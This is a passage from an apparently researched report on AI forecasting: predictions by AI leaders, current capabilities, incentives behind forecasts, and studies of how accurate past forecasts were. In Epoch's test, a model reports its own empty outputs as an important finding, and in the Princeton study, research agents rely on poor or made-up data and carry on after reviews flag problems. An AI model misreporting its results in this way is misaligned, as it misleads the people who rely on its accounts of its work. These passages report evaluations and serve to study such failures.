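| Alexandr Wang (Meta), 22 November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | Greatly surpassing humanity in every field | None | Untestable |

So many of these deadlines are still in the future that a success rate calculated today would mean very little.

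Amodei's forecast of powerful AI is the most detailed about capability. He described a system that could use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He was much less definite about the date. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes the phrase "could come as early as 2026", which rules nothing out. Anthropic was more definite in March 2025, when it told the White House that it *expected* such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, so that forecast can be checked within months.

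Amodei made his prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and did not limit it to particular companies. Six months later, people still wrote most of the world's software. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This claim was narrower than his original prediction, but he had been much closer to the truth than a listener in March might have guessed. The share of code that AI writes also overstates the share of a programmer's job that AI does, since someone still has to decide what the program is for and check that it works.

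OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the clearest success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company announced in September that it had met this goal, set the previous autumn. Its system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

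Altman was vaguer about "novel insights" in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, but the conjectures that AI models settled in 2026 meet any reasonable definition of the phrase. He also wrote that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

### Failed promises and failed doubts

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists forecasts since the 1950s that have failed or not yet come due, and explains what was wrong with the failed ones. It leaves out every prediction that came true, so anyone who judged technology leaders by it would conclude that they are always wrong. It is also careless in places. It includes the 1970 *Life* magazine quotation that Marvin Minsky denied, and it treats Zuckerberg's 2016 statement as a forecast when he had called it one of his company's goals.

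Some predictions failed because the technology arrived later than predicted. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's licence. The boy turned 16 in about 2020, when driverless rides were available only in parts of Phoenix. Waymo, which grew out of Urmson's project, has since opened in several other cities.

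Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But the number of American radiologists grew, and hospitals are still so short of them that following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

Sceptics have also been confidently wrong. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2022 that text never explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Ordinary chatbots could answer the question by the following year. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn A grades in his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D, but GPT-4 got an A that March.

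More recent doubters have underestimated progress too. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

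Sceptical predictions can be as hard to test as hopeful ones. LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. Since then companies have made models larger, but they have also trained them to solve problems by trial and error and given them tools such as web browsers. If such a system reaches human level, LeCun can say he was right because the companies did more than scale, while his opponents can point out that the system was still built around a language model.

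### What AI can and cannot do now

AI can prove important new theorems, write most kinds of software and break into computer systems. It cannot yet do a whole research job without supervision, and it is clumsy with physical objects.

The best figures on research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

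Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones.

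A 46% success rate saves less labour than it seems to, because some failed attempts look finished and a person has to find them. Even so, when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

These figures also show how much working "under human direction" contributed to the research intern's success. Agents that need help with most half-day tasks can still do several days' work if a researcher divides it up and corrects them along the way.

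The research group Epoch AI ran a stricter test of whether AI could do its own employees' jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results on the points they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

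Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone, since the models may have earned the easier points. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher who did this would have to start again. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

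Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still be unable to take over an actual job.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by a Princeton team, tested AI agents on longer projects. The team asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers to write down their research questions. It then gave the agents those questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The researchers who had supplied the questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

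The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or made-up data. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats and carried on. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, which could explain a harsh grade but hardly explains why so much of the budget was left.

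The business professor Ethan Mollick had a similar experience with a more favorable test, which he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question about entrepreneurship and write a paper on it. The model found that Colorado had cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, while Britain had raised its fee from £12 to £50. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado and fell by about 17% in Britain, with no comparable change in later business activity. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

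The weakness in physical work is easier to see. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it around a warehouse perfectly, and the best could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Better control software might improve these results without any change to the models, and Altman's prediction about robots runs to the end of 2027.

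### Dates that move and words that change

Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) collects nine years of Musk's predictions. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything sometime between 2030 and 2040. In April 2024 he said it would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he changed this to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. After his August prediction about digital work, he said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or perhaps 2028.

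Each new deadline since 2024 has been later than the one before, so Free Press Journal's description of a timeline that keeps shrinking is true only up to 2024. The time between each prediction and its deadline has hardly changed. It was about 20 months in April 2024, between 11 and 23 months in January 2026, and 16 months on 31 August 2026.

A forecaster may have good reason to change a date, such as new evidence. Altman acknowledged a change of mind in September 2026, when he said that OpenAI might now be on a short path to superintelligence but that he had not thought so a year earlier. His account of his earlier view is hard to reconcile with *The Gentle Singularity*, which he had published three months before the time he was describing, and which opened by announcing that "the takeoff has started". Legg has been far more consistent. In 2011 he repeated an earlier forecast, and in 2023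 he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Definitions of AGI also shift. When Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares this claim with the model's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra scored 99.9% with special software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The higher score is a real achievement, since the model needed about half as many actions per level as people did. But the benchmark's organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

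Whether Brockman is right depends on the definition of AGI. AGI may be very near by Huang's definition, which is based on doing well in tests. Mollick requires only that an AI match most human experts in most of the thinking that people do on computers, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Astra falls far short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because much of that work is physical, such as lifting, cleaning and nursing.

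Executives can also replace the word. Son spoke of a singularity in 2017 and of artificial superintelligence in 2024. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. Because there was no agreed test for AGI, the company could move on to superintelligence without anyone establishing whether it had built AGI.

Wang's post of November 2026 gives no date, but it makes a checkable claim. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" and consist of specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". Some evidence supports this, since Astra's mistake about the length of answers was an error in setting up an experiment, and better control software does help robots. The Princeton agents count against it, because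 they had data, money and time but used them badly. Unless Wang counts the ability to recognise a promising idea as know-how, they lacked something closer to intelligence.

The narrower predictions have done better on the whole. OpenAI's prediction of an intern and Amodei's prediction about code each specified a kind of work and a date, and both came true at least in part. Comparing them with Musk's forecasts is not quite fair, because a company that sets a goal for its own product knows what is in its laboratory, can move staff onto the problem and decides what counts as success. Urmson's prediction was also narrow, and it failed. But when a narrow prediction fails, it is obvious what went wrong, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a machine is smarter than any one human.

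The researcher François Chollet forecast slower change. In 2021 he predicted that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years. He meant that computing would become a basic tool in each field, not that machines would replace the scientists. Many people disagreed with him then, but in 2026 he wrote that the prediction was becoming more obvious by the day. Musk called it "conservative".

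### Marcus against Musk

Two days after Musk's August prediction, Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared it with the one from April 2024 and argued that Musk had merely pushed back the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus had offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no answer. He was almost as annoyed with reporters, who in his view repeat Musk's forecasts without mentioning his record, as they did for a decade with his promises of driverless cars.

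Marcus is right about the record but less convincing when he treats the two predictions as the same. The first was that AI would be smarter than any one person, with no stated limits. The second excludes physical work, which makes it easier to fulfil, but demands superhuman performance at every digital task, which makes it much harder to fulfil and easier to refute. A single ordinary office task that people still do better than machines on 31 December 2027 would refute it.

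The best reply to Marcus is that a late prediction can still be right about the direction, and that sceptics have also misjudged the speed of progress. In one 2026 post, Marcus wrote that AI had met "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024, and in another he put the number at no more than two. One challenge is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Models have now produced computer-checked proofs of major new theorems and mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results may not satisfy the strict wording of either challenge, but "approximately zero" understates how close the models have come.

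METR's finding of a twofold acceleration also supports this reply. Mowshowitz considers it several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He finds that the tasks agents can reliably complete are far shorter than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam looked at how much real work agents could finish. Musk's prediction is about finishing work, so Naam's evidence bears on it more directly.

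OpenAI's figures provide a rough check on Musk's prediction. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose by 23 percentage points in the seven months to October. If success rates kept rising at the same pace for the 14 months from then to Musk's deadline at the end of 2027, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks and about 79% of those that take four to eight hours. Progress may well speed up, or slow down as only the hardest tasks remain. But even 92% would fall short of "anything digital", and finishing a task is a lower standard than doing it better than any person could.

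Unlike Musk, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a bet with Marcus. Brundage wins if AI can meet eight of the ten challenges by the end of 2027, the same deadline Musk has set.

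## Do these predictions serve the people who make them?

Technology leaders can benefit from a forecast years before anyone can tell whether it was right. Critics say that predicting superintelligence brings them money, recruits, influence over regulation and a reputation as the only people fit to manage it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others, and none of it settles whether anyone makes the predictions in order to gain them.

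### What a forecaster stands to gain

The strongest case that these predictions serve the people who make them is that they help raise money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in a 2025 report that AI companies make the claim of imminent AGI central to their pitch to investors. In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this the largest round any private technology start-up had raised, and says its explicit aim was to pay for AGI research. But OpenAI already had ChatGPT, so investors may have been paying for an existing product rather than the prospect of AGI.

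Safe Superintelligence is a clearer example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024, and by March 2025 it was reportedly worth $30 billion. It had no product and didn't plan to sell one until it had built a superintelligence. Its backers can only have been paying for the promise of superintelligence and for Sutskever's reputation.

There is less evidence about recruits. O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, that OpenAI attracted its staff "with talk of saving humanity", but he does not cite anyone who asked them why they joined. A more useful source is a private email that became public through the dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded it and later sued it. Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything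 was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". He was writing about openness, not about a forecast, but the founders evidently judged a public ideal partly by whom it would attract.

The critics are inconsistent about regulation. O'Sullivan says that warnings of catastrophe help companies to get "minimal regulation", and AI Now says that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". Yet O'Sullivan also complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest future models, who were mostly the companies making the predictions. The order exempted models below a certain size, so it wasn't the kind of rule that big firms sometimes welcome because small rivals can't afford to follow it. Government attention can also be expensive. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that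 investors might value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products.

The influence of people who make these predictions is easier to show than any lenient treatment they receive, since senators invited Sam Altman to testify about AI in May 2023. But they also invited Gary Marcus, who told them at the same hearing that AGI was not close.

AI Now is most persuasive about status. It argues that when people expect AGI to transform everything, they start treating engineers as experts on hospitals and schools and give less weight to nurses and parents. Its example is a paper in *Nature* that claimed an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors. The episode is a good example of overreach, but it does not show that talk of AGI gave the researchers their standing.

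### Reading the essays closely

Barkett tried to show how this kind of authority works on the page. Barkett compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 10,000 words that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the following month. The method was critical discourse analysis, which examines how a writer's wording and omissions make a social arrangement look natural. Barkett found the same four moves in both essays:

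- **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei dislikes people who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to foresee a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
- **Teleological naturalization.** The writer presents the choices of companies and investors as the natural course of history. Altman reduces decades of disputed research to three words, "deep learning worked".
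- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a problem and immediately sets it aside. On lost jobs, Altman writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer makes the company seem necessary without mentioning that it is a business. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", where "we" could be humanity or Anthropic. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue.

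The labels fit the quotations, but some of them would fit almost any hopeful essay about technology. Mentioning risks counts as the third move, yet a writer who left them out would look worse. Barkett replies that a real qualification would narrow the claims that follow it, and that Amodei's preface does not do this. That is debatable, because Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments in the physical world, and his main forecast for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, not the thousand years of progress he also considers.

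Barkett attributes the resemblance to both men leading companies at the front of the field, since rivals would otherwise have good reason to sound different. But Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman may simply share habits of thought. People with nothing to sell have also written this way. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought superintelligence was coming and that his tiny institute existed to build it. Comparing the two essays with hopeful ones by outsiders would test whether the companies' position explains much of the resemblance.

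Close reading cannot show why Altman and Amodei wrote as they did or whether readers believed them. Barkett says the self-exemption move is not evidence of bad faith.

O'Sullivan is less careful. He calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions" and says that the shift of attention from present harms to distant catastrophe is "neither accidental nor benign". Most of his evidence is that the companies gain from the shift, which does not prove they intended it. His best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit and never about saving humanity. That is plausible for Microsoft. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so money probably mattered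 to them too, but they may also have thought Altman was the best person to lead the work.

Belsunces Gonçalves focuses more on why the promises last. Ordinary hype surrounds a product that soon arrives and can disappoint people. In what he calls "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and investors need never lose interest. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. A promoter can change the definition of AGI if a predicted date passes, or talk about human survival if profits fail to appear.

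This describes Masayoshi Son's forecast very well, but not OpenAI's dated plan for a research intern. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is "not technically feasible", so he treats every confident forecast as fiction before examining it. He says that timelines often shift with funding cycles but does not compare the dates of forecasts and funding rounds. Both sets of dates are usually public, so someone should make that comparison.

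### How a promise draws resources

A promise can also attract resources without anyone intending to mislead. Sociologists of expectations study how claims about a future technology change what people do in the present. A laboratory says that something is possible within ten years, and a funder believes it and pays. The laboratory hires people and must now produce the results the funder expects. Rivals hear about the money and start their own programmes, and students choose the field because it has jobs. All of this makes the promise more likely to come true.

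Moore's law, which the computer industry turned from an observation into a target, shows how this works. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to every two years. Because a chip takes years to design, each company had to guess what its competitors would be selling by the time it finished. If everyone else expected a doubling, a company that planned for less would launch a chip that was already out of date. Makers of factory equipment planned for the same dates, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what everyone needed to have ready. The shared expectation helped produce the doubling, but only while physics allowed it, and progress slowed once the smallest parts of a chip were only dozens of atoms across.

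O'Sullivan sees the same process in AI. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to protect their own firms. Other kinds of AI research then lack funding. He objects that the future comes to match the prediction "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources". But if AGI did arrive on time, the prediction would have been accurate, whatever the reason. His political objection, that people who would have spent the money differently had no say, is stronger.

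The comparison with chips is limited because Moore's law gave every supplier a numerical target. A chip maker or power company can learn little from a forecast of AGI except that AI firms will want more of everything, and nobody can be sure that this will be enough to produce AGI.

### Signs that they mean it

The founders' emails show that they took AGI seriously in private. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the structure Musk wanted could let him become a dictator by controlling AGI. They would hardly have argued about this if they had thought AGI was only a slogan. In the same message Sutskever asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?",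 so Altman's closest colleagues had some of the doubts his critics have now.

The emails also show the founders thinking about appearances. OpenAI first planned to raise $100 million, but in November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. By OpenAI's later account, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Even the messages that look sincere are imperfect evidence, because the two sides in the lawsuit chose many of the emails the public has seen, and Altman was writing to a possible donor.

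Some people predicted superintelligence before there was money in it. I. J. Good did so in 1965, and the Extropians argued about it on a mailing list in the 1990s. Shane Legg published his forecast in 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, but he was repeating one he had made earlier. The idea did not begin as marketing, but we can infer little from that about the motives of executives who took it up after 2022, when it had become very profitable.

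The best evidence of what ordinary employees believe is a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups mostly agreed about the present. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a professional. But nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

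Staff also made predictions that a company would not want to advertise. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that most expected American unemployment, then 4.2%, to pass 12% by 2030. But they were answering their employer's questions while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and even a forecast of mass unemployment implies that the product is powerful.

Anthropic's actions are harder to fake than its statements. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that by August its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This shows that Anthropic finds today's AI very useful. It is weaker evidence that anyone there expects superintelligence, and 95% of the staff in the survey expected the company's headcount to grow within a year.

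Employees' fears are more telling than their hopes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Most of these people stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how typical they are. But Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written under his own name in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

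O'Sullivan dismisses Anthropic's caution as "safety theatre", but employees who agreed would have little reason to frighten the company's shareholders. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, but nothing shows that the article caused the fall.

The companies' decisions are mixed evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public soon, so looking slow could have cost it money. The same month Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that seemed stronger than its best public one, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) adds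 that the company was not slowing development in general. Holding back a model costs a company sales, but it can still use the model for its own research.

### Belief, selection and interest

People can sincerely believe something that they would not believe if they worked elsewhere. Suppose that 100 engineers out of 1,000 expect AGI soon. If 20% of them apply to a company trying to build it, and only 1% of the other 900 do, the company gets 20 believers and nine doubters. More than two-thirds of its applicants then sincerely hold a view that nine-tenths of the engineers reject. Similarly, if investors prefer the boldest plans, the founders who become famous will be unusually confident.

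In the survey, Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected 33%, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Technical training and experience with AI therefore explain only a little of the difference. Much of the rest could come from selection, the shares that employees own, or knowledge, because staff often try models that the public has not seen.

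Self-interest can also affect which conclusions a sincere person draws. Executives who fear AI can either stop developing it or accept Legg's argument for reaching superintelligence first, and only the second lets them keep their company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear they would lose the lead if they held back.

Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, and it will find investors more easily if they doubt language models. Scholars who study the present harms of AI compete for attention with those who study superintelligence, and O'Sullivan complains that funding draws young researchers to superintelligence. AI Now wants tighter control of the industry, which is easier to argue for if AGI is a myth. Its 2025 report said that AI only remixes what people have made,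 which is hard to maintain now that models have proved important new theorems. Even people who warn about superintelligence can gain from doing so. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune.

### Telling strategy from sincerity

A forecaster who is only being strategic can be expected to give different dates to different audiences, perhaps a near one to investors and a distant one to regulators. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Altman has said the world will go on "in mostly the same way" after AGI and has also promised enormous abundance. To show that such contrasts are strategic, someone would have to collect what a leader told each audience in the same month and look for a pattern.

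Private forecasts would be better still. If a company tells the public that AI will do all its programming in two years, its budget for the third year should not include thousands of new programmers. Boards, auditors and courts can see such documents, and so could a regulator who asked for them.

People who bet on predictions they don't believe can expect to lose money, so Miles Brundage's wager with Marcus is better evidence of sincerity than Musk's silence, although a billionaire may just not care about a million dollars. Bets on catastrophe are harder to arrange because nobody can collect after the end of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky found a way round this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet resembles a high-interest loan, and taking it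 makes financial sense only for someone who thinks he may never have to repay it. The stake is small, but the method would work with larger ones.

Contracts can involve far more money. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such announcement, and that Microsoft's rights would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Microsoft would have had little reason to bargain for rights to those models if it had been certain that AGI could not arrive by 2032. If outsiders knew what Microsoft gave up in exchange, they could roughly estimate how likely it thought AGI was by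 that date.

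## How accurate have AI forecasts been when checked systematically?

Since 2012, researchers have collected many AI forecasts and compared them with what happened. The best-known early study's conclusion that experts predict AI no better than anyone else was based on a misread spreadsheet. Later studies have found that AI researchers forecast milestones a few years away fairly well, but that most forecasters expected machines to become good at mathematics much later than they did.

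### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Only 95 gave a date for AI at roughly human level. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. This sometimes took guesswork, since "within thirty years" may describe either a range or a deadline.

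The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 predictions by experts looked almost the same as 33 by non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this finding in a 2014 follow-up. When they left out dates after 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, then noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a date. It marked predictions that relied on expert judgement, the speaker's own or somebody else's, without further reasons. I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed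 Minsky quotation, was counted as an expert.

Both men accepted the correction, but Sotala (2016) argued that their broader conclusion still held. Experts still disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and psychologists have found that people develop good judgement mainly on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. These are good reasons to distrust an expert's predicted date, but they don't show that experts know no more than other people.

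AI Impacts then cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and most repeat predictions by the same person, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* groups the forecasters by what they worked on. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers trying to build AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, but an 18-year gap is about what one would expect if people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

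AI Impacts also found that the dates predicted in surveys are roughly ten years later than those in public statements by similar people. Surveys include people who would never have announced a date, while those who volunteer one often have something exciting to say.

### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. In their data, 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the other 33 clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, but nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range. The usual explanation for twenty-year predictions is that the date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away to embarrass the researcher before retirement.

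The correction weakened the claim further. Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession and counted those that put AI 10 to 25 years away, a wider range. These made up 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers and 47% of those by futurists, but only 27% of those by other AI researchers. The habit of predicting AI within that range seems to be found mostly among people who focus on AGI.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

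The most damaging part of the 2012 paper concerned 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They closely resembled the full collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference fails. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions are therefore shorter on average than the full collection, even though people's habits never changed. If the failed predictions instead closely resemble the full collection, the older and newer predictions must have differed.

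AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, although the six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. Forecasters may be ignoring the evidence and choosing a date that is a comfortable number of years away. But someone who has no idea when a breakthrough will come, and sees none for twenty years, could also reasonably give the same answer as before.

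All these studies have the same sampling problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts were working for the Singularity Institute, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. The institute's co-founder, Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. A cluster of forecasts around twenty years may therefore reflect one social network, and the collection can't show whether AI researchers in general follow the same pattern.

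### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil is easier to check, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong and colleagues divided this description into 172 statements and asked volunteers from Reddit and the forum Less Wrong to rate them from true to false. Eighteen people signed up, but only nine took part. They worked through the statements in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 ratings, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, working under looser conditions, was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side.

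Kurzweil himself counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) breaks this down into 89 that he called entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. For instance, he had predicted that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. A few such displays existed in 2009, so he counted this as a success and pointed out that he had never said they would be common. The volunteers were told to ask whether a statement would have been useful to somebody planning in 1999, and most of those planners would have wanted to know whether the glasses would sell.

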